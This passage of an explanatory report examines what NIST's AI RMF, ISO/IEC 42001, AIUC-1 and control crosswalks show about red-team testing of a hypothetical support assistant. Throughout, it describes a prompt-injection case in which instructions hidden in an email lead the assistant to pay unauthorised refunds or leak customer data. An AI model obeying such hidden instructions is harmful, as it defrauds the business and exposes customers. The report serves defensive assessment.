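The Playbook is also voluntary, but its suggestions for 2.7 are far more concrete than the outcome. NIST suggests red-team exercises under adversarial or stressful conditions to study how the system fails and whether it recovers, with the results and the range of conditions tested both documented. NIST also suggests tracking measures such as the rate of abnormal events, downtime, incident response times and "time-to-bypass", which presumably means how long an attacker needs to get past a protection. The assistant's report contains no times, so a reader can't tell whether the team found its first working attack after three minutes or three days. Three days would indicate a harder target, but either test could have ended with 12 successes in 400.

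Another suggestion is to use red teaming to look for mismatches between "claimed and actual system performance". Testers would start with a claim, whereas sellers tend to start with a finished test and look for questions it might answer. If the seller's website promises that the assistant never reveals one customer's data to another, the testers try to prove that promise false. The 200 failed attempts to get another customer's data would then be evidence about a specific promise, provided the testers used the routes a real attacker would.

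In the Playbook, NIST also suggests verifying that third-party AI resources undergo security audits, and lists a third party's failure to provide relevant security information as a possible sign of risk. The third party is the model's maker when the assistant's seller does the assessment, and the seller when the buyer does it. A buyer can therefore record a seller's refusal to share any test results as a finding in its risk assessment, although the seller may have good reasons to withhold the attack texts.

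Buyers can also borrow from the Playbook's documentation questions. One that NIST repeats under several subcategories is about which tests, if any, the organisation has run to find the system's errors and limits, so a seller can't answer it with just "yes".

The Playbook is weaker on attacks specific to language models. Its 2.7 entry lists common concerns: adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), and theft of models or data through the system's interfaces. The list omits prompt injection, the main danger to the support assistant.

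NIST covers generative AI in a separate document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on July 26, 2024. A profile applies a general framework to one technology, sector or use. This one describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing them. It is therefore a closer match than the framework alone for a product built on a language model. But its actions are also suggestions, which organisations choose according to their goals and priorities, so "aligned with NIST AI 600-1" has the same weakness as "we follow the AI RMF". A seller that relies on the profile should identify each action it took and attach the test record that shows it.

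### Outcomes that limit what a test can show

Several other Measure subcategories limit what a seller can conclude from a test. They work quite well as a specification for the test report.

Under Measure 1.1, an organisation starts with the most significant risks and documents any risks it will not or cannot measure. The Playbook suggests giving a reason for each omission. For example, the assistant's seller might have to write that it tested no attacks in Spanish because nobody on the team spoke the language. Sellers may be reluctant to send customers such a list, but without it, a customer who reads "tested for prompt injection" cannot tell what was left untested.

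Under Measure 2.1, the organisation documents its test sets, its metrics and details of its tools. A usable test report already contains most of this, except perhaps the attack texts. NIST's purpose is partly to make tests repeatable, so that a different tester can run the same attacks after the next update and compare the results. Measure 2.1 does not require the seller to give these records to buyers.

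Measure 2.3 requires a demonstration under conditions similar to deployment, and the Playbook suggests documenting any differences. Testers often work with a copy of the system that has a few invented customers and an empty mailbox. The real assistant may have to read a thread of forty messages, some forwarded from elsewhere, with an instruction buried in the middle. If the seller tested only short, single emails, the report should record that so the buyer can judge whether its own mail is similar.

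Measure 2.5 goes further, because the organisation must document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. The Playbook breaks the problem into three kinds of validity, and a security test can fall short on any of them:

- Construct validity means that a test measures what it claims to measure. If the judge marks an attack successful whenever the assistant's reply promises a refund, the test measures promises. The seller presumably cares about payments.
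- Internal validity means that nothing else explains the result. If the payment software was down for half the test, many attacks may have failed for that reason, and the assistant deserves no credit for them.
- External validity means that the result holds in other settings. A customer that connects the assistant to its own order database has created a setting that the testers never saw.

Measure 1.3, the outcome on independence, calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A colleague from another team is enough. The AICM's penetration-testing control requires independent third parties, so a test by the seller's own security staff could satisfy Measure 1.3 but fail the AICM control. NIST also suggests checking whether the testers have the independence, resources and incentives to find problems, which would make someone whose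 bonus depends on the launch date a poor choice.

Measure 2.4 concerns monitoring in production, so a pre-launch test report is not evidence for it. The Playbook suggests comparing figures from live use with those from earlier tests. That is difficult for attacks, because the testers knew which 400 emails contained one, but nobody labels the malicious emails in a live mailbox. The seller therefore can't calculate the same success rate, but it can count refunds that staff later reversed, for example, or tool calls that a rule blocked. A sudden rise in either would be a reason to investigate.

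Finally, under Measure 2.13 the organisation evaluates the testing itself. The Playbook warns that measurement approaches can be oversimplified or gamed, and can miss important differences between contexts. An obvious thing to check is the automated judge, which marked 388 of the 400 attempts unsuccessful. Suppose people reread a random 50 of those and found that 10 had succeeded. That would suggest the judge missed about 78 successes among the 388, and that the true total was closer to 90 than 12. A buyer who reads only "12 of 400" cannot detect this, so a record of such a check is one of the more valuable pages a seller can attach.

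### What Manage adds once a test finds a weakness

Measure ends with documented results, and the Manage function covers what follows. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. Someone has to review the 12 successful attacks and decide whether the assistant may be released. The test report can inform this decision, but evidence that anyone made it has to come from elsewhere, such as a dated release approval that refers to the report.

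The organisation then ranks the documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources (Manage 1.2) and plans responses to the high-priority ones (Manage 1.3). The options NIST lists include mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk. The assistant's seller could mitigate the risk by having a member of staff approve each refund, avoid it by removing the assistant's power to pay, or transfer some of the cost through insurance. The framework also allows the seller to accept the risk, write down why, and change nothing. A seller can therefore truthfully say "We manage prompt-injection risk in line with the NIST AI RMF" while leaving a known weakness unrepaired.

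Manage 1.4 matters most to buyers. Under it, the organisation documents the risks that remain for end users and for "downstream acquirers", meaning those who obtain the system from it. A seller that does this properly has already written much of what a buyer wants to know. But the subcategory covers only documentation, so the seller could keep the document to itself. Buyers should cite Manage 1.4 when they ask for the document, because a seller that claims to apply the whole framework will find it awkward to explain not having it.

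Other parts of Manage deal with failures after release. Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to disengage or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Under Manage 4.3, the organisation tells the relevant people about incidents and errors. A drill would be good evidence for 2.3 and 2.4. The seller could stage a successful injection on a test copy and time how long staff take to disable refunds. This would also supply some of the resilience evidence missing from the attack report.

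No Manage subcategory explicitly requires a retest after a repair. The closest outcomes are Manage 4, where the organisation regularly monitors its risk treatments, and Measure 1.2, where it regularly assesses whether existing controls work. Running another round of attacks on the assistant is the natural way to meet both.

### The revision and the unfinished drafts

Version 1.0 is still the version to cite, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the plan, and in August it still described a revised version as "in progress". NIST will revise the Playbook once the framework is done.

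The instruction doesn't mention security, so the substance of Measure 2.7 may well stay the same, but its number might change. The parts most likely to be changed include Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, and if NIST deletes subcategories, it might renumber others. Sellers can write "AI RMF 1.0, Measure 2.7" in full in their mappings so that later readers know which version they meant.

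NIST's own pages do not confirm the draft AI RMF 2.0 that some websites have announced. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* claims that NIST published the draft on April 8, 2026, with a profile for AI agents and a crosswalk to the EU's AI Act. NIST did release a concept note on April 7 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, and its main framework page continued to describe version 1.0 as under revision. A questionnaire answer that claims alignment with "AI RMF 2.0" therefore refers to a document that NIST has not announced, and a buyer should ask which document the seller read.

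Two other NIST projects, both unfinished, would be more specific about security than the AI RMF. One is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as IR 8596. It adapts the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, NIST's general guidance on managing cybersecurity risk, to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI, and is meant to supplement existing frameworks, not replace them. Like the AI RMF, the CSF has a Govern function, so an answer that cites "NIST Govern" without naming the framework is ambiguous.

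The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and Megas and colleagues took comments on it until January 30, 2026. NIST planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, according to *Draft NIST Guidelines Rethink Cybersecurity for the AI Era*, a news release reproduced by EIN Presswire. NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. A seller can use the draft to plan its testing, but it would be premature to claim compliance.

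The other project concerns SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page lists five planned uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. So far NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The single-agent overlay would probably suit the support assistant best, because the assistant acts on emails and pays refunds, but NIST has not yet published a draft of it.

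The "Super Intelligence" in these titles comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directed US agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on October 20. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order changes federal terminology and leaves earlier documents as they were. The AI RMF has kept its name for now, even on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) topic page, last modified on September 30, 2026. Buyers may see both "COSAiS" and "COSIS" used for the same project, and a seller that switches to the new name has not necessarily done any new work.

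## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: what two certificates say about testing

NIST issues no certificate for following its framework, but a company can get one for ISO/IEC 42001 by convincing an outside body that it runs a working management system for AI. Testing is part of that system, though the company largely decides which tests to run and which results are good enough. AIUC-1, a newer private scheme for AI agents, comes closer to a product test because its operator attacks the agent before certifying it and tests it again every quarter. However, the scheme's published testing requirements set no maximum rate of successful attacks, and its operator also sells insurance for certified agents.

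### How ISO/IEC 42001 is built

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023. Every certified organisation must meet its numbered clauses, but selects the controls it needs from a list in Annex A. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) includes the early clauses. Under clause 4, the organisation determines what its management system covers. Clause 5 covers leadership, the AI policy and roles, and clause 6 covers planning, including an AI risk assessment in 6.1.2. The organisation then decides how to treat the risks, and separately assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. Later clauses cover monitoring and measurement, internal audit and corrective action.

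The seller's risk assessment for the support assistant would record that a stranger can obtain a refund by hiding instructions in an email. To treat this risk, the seller might choose a refund limit and an input filter. The impact assessment would cover people outside the company, such as a customer whose data leaks. Under monitoring and measurement, the seller decides what to measure and when, which could include the attack success rate for each release. An internal auditor checks that staff ran the tests. If something has gone wrong, the seller takes corrective action by dealing with the cause and then reviewing whether the fix worked.

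That last step is stricter than anything in NIST's Manage function, which does not explicitly require a retest. But it applies only to a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and here the company may have set the requirement itself. As with NIST's risk tolerances, a lenient limit could let the seller leave the weakness behind the 12 successful attacks unfixed without breaching the corrective action clause.

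### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

*ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), a guide from the compliance-software company SureCloud, counts 38 controls in nine areas, numbered A.2 to A.10. A red-team report on the assistant would be useful evidence in only a few of those areas.

| Area | Controls | What the assistant's test report could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.2 AI policies | 3 | Nothing |
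| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Nothing |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A record of the testing tools |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Examples of how an attacker could harm customers |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Results to compare with the seller's thresholds |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Very little |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Weaknesses that users may need to know about |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Signs that attackers can push the assistant beyond its intended use |
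| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Evidence to share with customers |

Most of the test evidence belongs in A.6, where one control covers verification and validation, which here mean checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The organisation chooses and documents its own methods and criteria. Few-Wiegratz lists a report of test results against defined thresholds as typical evidence for this area, so the assistant's report would fit if the seller had set a threshold beforehand.

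The guide's lists of evidence don't include a red-team report, so a company could try to satisfy the control by testing only whether the assistant answers customers' questions correctly. If the company's risk assessment named prompt injection, an auditor would have good grounds to object that the company hadn't tested for a danger it had identified. If the risk assessment left prompt injection out, the auditor would have to notice the omission before objecting.

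Another control in A.6 covers operation and monitoring. Event logs and alerts about blocked tool calls can support it, but a pre-launch report can't. Few-Wiegratz says companies often put off monitoring until after deployment, and their models then get worse in use without anyone reviewing them.

Under the controls in A.10, the seller investigates its suppliers, including the model's maker, whose own red-team results are useful evidence here. The seller also takes account of its customers' needs and settles who is responsible for what. For example, the assistant's seller could tell customers which refund limit it tested.

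Clause 6.1.3 requires a Statement of Applicability, which lists the ISO controls an organisation applies or leaves out, with reasons. The assistant's seller could reasonably exclude some controls on training data, because it uses another company's finished model. The model maker's own tests would be a weak reason to exclude verification and validation, because they did not cover the assistant.

Companies often seem to exclude controls without good justification. In Few-Wiegratz's guide, Matt Davies, SureCloud's chief product officer, says he regularly sees a strong AI policy alongside a statement of applicability that marks half of Annex A "not applicable" without evidence. A company doesn't have to publish its statement, but a buyer can ask for it and check in a few minutes whether it includes the controls on testing and monitoring, though an included control may still work badly.

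ISO sells the text of the standard, so many people rely on free descriptions, some of which contain mistakes. The Secure Controls Framework dates the standard to 2024 in its title and to 2023 a few lines below. Few-Wiegratz calls A.4 the area with the most controls, but the same guide lists five for A.4 and nine for A.6. Errors in individual control numbers are harder to spot, so sellers should check the numbers they cite in a questionnaire, including any that a testing tool adds automatically, against a licensed copy.

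### What the auditors examine

A company usually goes through a two-stage audit before it gets the certificate. In Stage 1, according to startiso's *Module 5*, an anonymous training guide, auditors review the documentation, judge whether the organisation is ready and plan Stage 2, but don't yet decide on certification. In Stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe, mainly by interviewing people and reading records. Few-Wiegratz writes that auditors want to see how a policy affects "what someone does on Tuesday morning". At the assistant's seller, an auditor might pick a spring release and ask for its test report, the threshold and the name of the person who approved it.

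Auditors work from samples because a company may have more records than they could read in a few days. If it runs 30 AI systems, the auditor might look closely at four, and at three releases of each. The assistant may not be among the four, and the certificate would be the same either way.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body audits part of the management system at least once a year, in what is called a surveillance audit, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. These later audits matter because a new certificate can be based on very short records. Few-Wiegratz describes a 90-day route to readiness for companies that already have ISO 27001 governance. On that schedule, the company puts its controls in place between days 41 and 70 and begins its internal audit on day 71. An auditor who arrives soon afterwards may find one test report and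 one release approval, which show that staff followed the procedure once but not that they keep following it. A buyer should therefore ask for the date of the latest surveillance audit as well as the date of the certificate.

Certification bodies have their own standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, such as what their auditors need to know about AI. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, checks that a certification body is competent. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits AI companies, dates ANAB's first accreditation for ISO 42001 to September 2024, so certification bodies could issue accredited certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Auditors who meet the newer standard should understand prompt injection better, but they still audit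 the management system and don't attack the product.

A buyer also needs to know the certificate's scope, meaning the parts of the organisation and the activities that its management system covers. A company can certify the way it develops one product and leave out another, or certify only its own use of AI, such as a document search for its staff, and leave out the assistant it sells. In both cases it could truthfully write "We are ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website.

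Even a detailed announcement may leave a certificate's scope unclear. UiPath, which sells automation software, holds both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates. Its press release about AIUC-1 names Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot among the products that testers examined. The release also mentions the ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certificate but doesn't give its scope, so a reader can't tell whether that certificate covers the development of those products, all of UiPath's work on AI, or something narrower. A buyer would need to compare the scope statement on the certificate with the product on offer.

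If the assistant is in scope and the auditor examines it, the outcome still depends on how the seller handled the test results. If only 2 of 400 attacks succeeded but nobody compared the result with a threshold or approved the release, the auditor should record a nonconformity. If 120 succeeded and the seller stopped the release, found the cause and scheduled a retest, the seller followed its process correctly, even though its product was much weaker. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars companies from putting a management-system certification mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers could take the mark as a statement about the product.

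### Why a good process may be worth more than a good result

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that buyers should care more about the process than about any single result. The test covered one version of the assistant on one date, but a buyer will use the assistant for years, and the seller will change its model, instructions and tools many times.

Suppose two sellers offer similar assistants. In March, the first seller tests its assistant against 400 attacks, none of which succeeds, and has no plan to test again. The second seller, which tests every release, finds that 12 of 400 attacks succeed. In June, both switch to a newer model that follows hidden instructions more readily. The second seller finds 60 successful attacks in its routine test and holds back the release until it has fixed the problem. The first seller learns about the problem from a customer who has lost money. A buyer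 who compared only the March reports would have chosen the first seller.

An audit also provides information that buyers can't easily get for themselves. During a trial, a buyer with some skill can test how the assistant handles malicious emails, but can't watch the seller's staff decide whether to delay a profitable release or check whether the seller made a repair it promised last year. An auditor with access to the records can look for evidence of both.

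This is a good argument, but it depends on the quality of the tests. A company could run the same 50 well-known jailbreaks before every release, record that they all failed, and follow its own procedure perfectly for years. A competent auditor might question such a weak test, but the standard gives no list of attacks to compare it with. The first seller's single test, if skilled people designed it, could then be more informative than the second seller's whole archive.

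The best evidence combines the two. If the second seller can show three reports in which comparable attacks succeeded 9%, 5% and 3% of the time, and a record of the repairs made between tests, the buyer can see the process working. The certificate makes it more likely that such reports exist, so the buyer has reason to ask why if a certified seller cannot produce them.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 for AI agents in 2025. According to Sensiba (2026), ISO 42001 concerns governance across an organisation, whereas AIUC-1 evaluates individual agents and systems of agents. The requirements appear in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The version of July 15, 2026 has 51 active requirements in six areas: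 data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The requirements that apply depend on the agent, and some, such as a quality management system, are optional.

Many of the requirements are about documents and safeguards, as in ISO/IEC 42001. Six are about repeated testing, and they cover:

- attacks such as prompt injection (B001)
- harmful outputs (C010)
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope (C011)
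- other high-risk outputs that the company has identified (C012)
- hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact (D002)
- unauthorised tool calls (D004)

Five of these explicitly call for outside experts to test at least every three months. The exception is B001, the one most relevant to an attacker. Its title is "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", but the requirement itself calls only for an adversarial testing programme. The more detailed measures beneath it give the quarterly frequency but don't mention an outside tester either. In practice, AIUC treats B001 as an external evaluation and carries out the recurring tests itself.

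One of AIUC's examples is similar to the support assistant: an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The seller would provide the agent's tool restriction settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its scope. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so an agent could be certified without it.

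A test like this would show whether an attacker can extract money, which the assistant's existing evidence may not show. D004 requires the tester to examine what the agent does with its tools. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a seller choose such a test but does not name it.

If the seller changes the model a week after AIUC's quarterly test, customers could use the new version for most of the quarter before outside testers attack it. AIUC-1 partly covers this gap. Under E004, the seller documents which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a material change to the system's main instructions or the removal of a safeguard. Under C002, it tests those changes internally before deployment. The evidence for the newest version may therefore come from the seller's own staff, even though the certificate on the website refers to third-party testing.

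AIUC recommends that financial institutions take a broader approach. Its submission lists changes that should prompt a targeted reassessment, including changes to tools, permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds. Raising the assistant's refund limit would be one such change.

### What counts as a pass

None of the six testing requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. Under C001, the company grades the severity of its risks based on its own circumstances and risk tolerance, much as it would under NIST's framework. A buyer therefore can't tell from the certificate how well an agent had to perform.

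AIUC's partners describe the tests in ways that suggest a clearer standard. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of the auditing firm Schellman, state that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". If passing required every attack to fail, the support assistant would not pass, because 12 attacks on it succeeded. But *What is AIUC-1*, a page by the AI voice company ElevenLabs, says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. A buyer should ask for those rates and the threshold that applied.

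Certified companies tend to publish the number of tests rather than the results. UiPath reports that evaluators tested its products across more than 2,000 risk scenarios, which is an activity claim. In the same release, it states that the certification validates that its agents "operate safely and securely in real-world business environments", which is a protection claim. It doesn't report how many scenarios the products failed, the result that should connect the two claims. That result may be excellent, but 2,000 tests could produce no failures or several hundred.

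AIUC has described the meaning of its certificate in different ways. When Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certification, it quoted Dattani as saying that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Less than three months later, in a submission that lists Dattani as a contributor, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor a broader assurance assessment should imply a guarantee of safety. It also wrote that the institution using an agent, not the assessor, decides whether the risk is acceptable. The submission is a better guide for buyers to what the certificate supports, because it was written to advise regulators, whereas the press release was marketing.

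### Who runs AIUC-1 and who gains from it

For AIUC-1 certification, AIUC runs the technical tests and an accredited auditor examines the company's controls. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba had received full accreditation by November, after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, a customer-service AI company. BSI also offers audits of operational controls for the scheme (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

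Companies in several industries now hold AIUC-1 certification, and many announce themselves as the first in their category. UiPath was the first enterprise automation platform to be certified, and Fieldguide was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine called itself the first certified agentic financial operations platform. The accounting firm KPMG also has a certified AI capability. AIUC-1 also appears in the registry that houses STAR for AI. *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) includes an AIUC-1 entry for a sales-coaching product.

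The main objection to the scheme is that AIUC has too many roles. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

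Part of this criticism also applies to ISO/IEC 42001. A company that wants an ISO certificate also chooses and pays its certification body, and it proposes the scope. But ISO writes the standard without certifying anyone, separate bodies do the audits, and accreditation bodies supervise them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids certification bodies from offering consulting on management systems, so that they don't audit their own advice. AIUC has no such separation. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team first helps the applicant fix gaps in its policies and technical safeguards, and then tests the result. An outside auditor reviews the evidence afterwards, but AIUC itself runs the technical tests that distinguish AIUC-1 from ISO/IEC 42001.

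AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This could be an advantage over an ordinary auditor, who has usually been paid by the time anything goes wrong. The size of the advantage depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself would bear. The podcast notes mention insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers take on risks. If other insurers carry most of the losses, AIUC loses less from a careless certificate, though they would presumably stop working with it after enough bad claims. An insurer also cares mainly about losses that lead to claims, while a buyer may care just as much about an embarrassing leak of customer emails that never leads to one.

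In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This could make the scheme more credible, because the AICPA has more experience than a startup in setting rules for independent auditors, but it does not by itself change who attacks the agents or who sets the threshold.

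Zeltser still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and advises buyers to look for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as well. Zeltser also recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the AIUC-1 audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, warns in its submission that if many institutions rely on a few assurance providers or testing methods, they can all become falsely confident at the same time. The warning applies to AIUC-1 itself, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate. If its collection of attacks lacks a technique that criminals have discovered, every certified agent could have the same undetected weakness, and repeating the same tests each quarter would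 not reveal it.

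## Crosswalks: matching one framework's controls to another's

A seller that has filed a test report under NIST's framework may next have to address ISO/IEC 42001 or the AICM. Crosswalks help it find the related items in the other document. But many of the matches are only partial, so a report that supports one item may provide little evidence for the item matched to it. Chaining crosswalks is riskier, because two partial matches in a row can link items that have nothing in common.

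### NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

NIST publishes a crosswalk that lists the related items of ISO/IEC 42001 beside each AI RMF subcategory. Its heading cites the final draft international standard (FDIS), so NIST worked from that draft rather than the published version. The difference probably matters little, because the life-cycle control numbers match those the Secure Controls Framework lists for the published standard, and the titles differ only slightly. NIST cites many items by their numbers in Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls in Annex A. For example, B.6.2.4 is the guidance for control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation.

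Three rows show how the matching works:

| AI RMF outcome | ISO/IEC 42001 items that NIST lists |
| --- | --- |
| Measure 2.7, on security and resilience | Data for development; roles and responsibilities; alignment with other policies; impact assessment process; objectives for responsible development; documentation of design and development; objectives for responsible use |
| Measure 2.6, on safety | Verification and validation; operation and monitoring; event logs; AI risk assessment |
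| Measure 2.2, on evaluations with human subjects | Verification and validation |

A red-team report fits best under the verification and validation control, but NIST's crosswalk leaves that control out of the row for Measure 2.7. The control appears in 12 other rows, including the row on human subjects, where it is the only match. NIST gives no reasons for individual matches, so the omission could be deliberate or a mistake. The crosswalk does contain some mistakes. It lists Govern 5.2 twice with different matches, and it gives B.2.2 the title "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another.

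All seven matches for Measure 2.7 concern how an organisation works or what it writes down, while that outcome concerns the security of one system. One match is with roles and responsibilities. The two are related because tests are more likely to happen if the support assistant's seller has put someone in charge of security testing. But appointing someone does not evaluate the assistant, and a test report covering 400 attacks may not show who was in charge.

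Scarfone and colleagues call this kind of table a concept crosswalk. It records that two items are related but not how, so readers still have to study both items in context. They recommend documenting who a crosswalk is for, why those people would use it and how complete it is. NIST's table for ISO/IEC 42001 includes none of this information. A company working on Measure 2.7 can use the table as a reading list of these seven related items.

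Other publishers make different matches. HITRUST's *What about ISO 42001* matches AI red teaming to clause 8 of the standard, which covers operational planning and control. It warns that HITRUST's requirements may not fully cover the ISO items listed beside them. A seller deciding where its red-team report belongs would do better to read the ISO controls than to choose between the two tables.

### Describing a match with set theory

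Scarfone and colleagues also describe a method that records more about each match. The mapper treats each item as a set of things that it calls for, then chooses one of five relations between the sets. The relation determines how far a company that fully meets item A has also met item B:

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | A company that fully meets A has met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | A and B have the same content | All of B |
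| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | All of B |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | Part of B |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | Part of B |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | None of B, as far as the mapping shows |

"Subset of" is easy to read backwards. Suppose control A requires a prompt-injection test before release, and control B requires that test and a repeat after every model change. A is a subset of B, so a seller with full evidence for B has also met A, but a seller that tested only before release has not met B.

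The mapper also gives a rationale, which is syntactic if they compared the items' wording, semantic if they compared the meaning, and functional if they compared what happens when people carry out the two items. The choice of rationale can change the relationship the mapper records. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST outcomes on managing identities and credentials that are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The outcomes intersect on a syntactic rationale but are equal on a semantic one, provided that the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

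Mappers can add a score for the strength of the match. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale from 0 to 10. Equal items score 10 and unrelated items 0. For the other relations, 7 to 9 means the items are much more similar than different, 4 to 6 means they are about as similar as different, and 1 to 3 means they are mostly different. The score is optional and has no set method of calculation, so it reflects one expert's judgement. Barrett and colleagues also restrict it to documents at a similar level of detail. By that reasoning, a score for the match between a test report and a control would mean very little.

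Supportive mapping, another style that Scarfone and colleagues describe, suits test evidence better. The mapper records that one item helps achieve another, in whole or in part, and can add whether it is essential or only one way to do so. In one of their examples, a developer of encryption software maps test results to the requirements of a federal standard. The assistant's report supports Measure 2.7 in part. It is one of several ways to help meet that measure, because the seller could also have evaluated security by reviewing the design.

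### The Secure Controls Framework's mappings

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a catalogue of controls. The SCF's experts compare each law or framework with these controls instead of comparing laws and frameworks with each other. The SCF's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* reports more than 262 mapped documents.

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) matches Measure 2.7 to two controls, both on a functional rationale. The relationship is "equal", with a strength of 10, for AAT-10.5, which calls for mechanisms to "evaluate the security and resilience" of AI systems to be deployed. It is "intersects with", with a strength of 5, for a control on achieving resilience.

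Calling Measure 2.7 and AAT-10.5 "equal" is generous. Measure 2.7 calls for the system to have been evaluated and the findings documented, while AAT-10.5 calls for mechanisms to evaluate it and doesn't mention documentation. A single documented test of the assistant could arguably meet only Measure 2.7, and a testing procedure that nobody has used could meet only AAT-10.5. A functional rationale allows such differences, but Barrett and colleagues rank it as the least strict of the three rationales and advise mappers to use the strictest one that applies.

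The SCF matches ISO/IEC 42001's control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, to three of its own controls, which cover AI testing in general, assessing trustworthiness and validating the model. Each match is labelled "intersects with" and has a strength of 5. AAT-10.5 is not among the three controls, so the SCF's row for A.6.2.4, like NIST's row for Measure 2.7, gives no direct link between security evaluation and verification and validation. These judgements are hard to check because the SCF leaves out the text of the ISO controls, and readers have to buy the standard to see it.

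The SCF also uses strength scores differently from NIST. Barrett and colleagues reserve 10 for equal items, but the SCF also gives 10 when a requirement is a subset of an SCF control, presumably because a company that meets the larger control has met the requirement in full. That is sensible for checking coverage, but it means a 10 from the SCF may link a single narrow requirement to a very broad control.

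### How the Cloud Security Alliance labels gaps

The Cloud Security Alliance uses three labels instead of five relations. For each AICM control, it records whether another framework leaves no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. The comparison only measures how much of the AICM the other framework covers. Its *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* is meant to help companies certified under AIUC-1 meet the AICM, so "no gap" means that AIUC-1 covers what the AICM control requires. In set terms, the AICM control is equal to, or a subset of, what AIUC-1 requires.

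Bregkou reports these counts for the 247 controls in version 1.1:

| Framework compared with the AICM | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIC4, the German government's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

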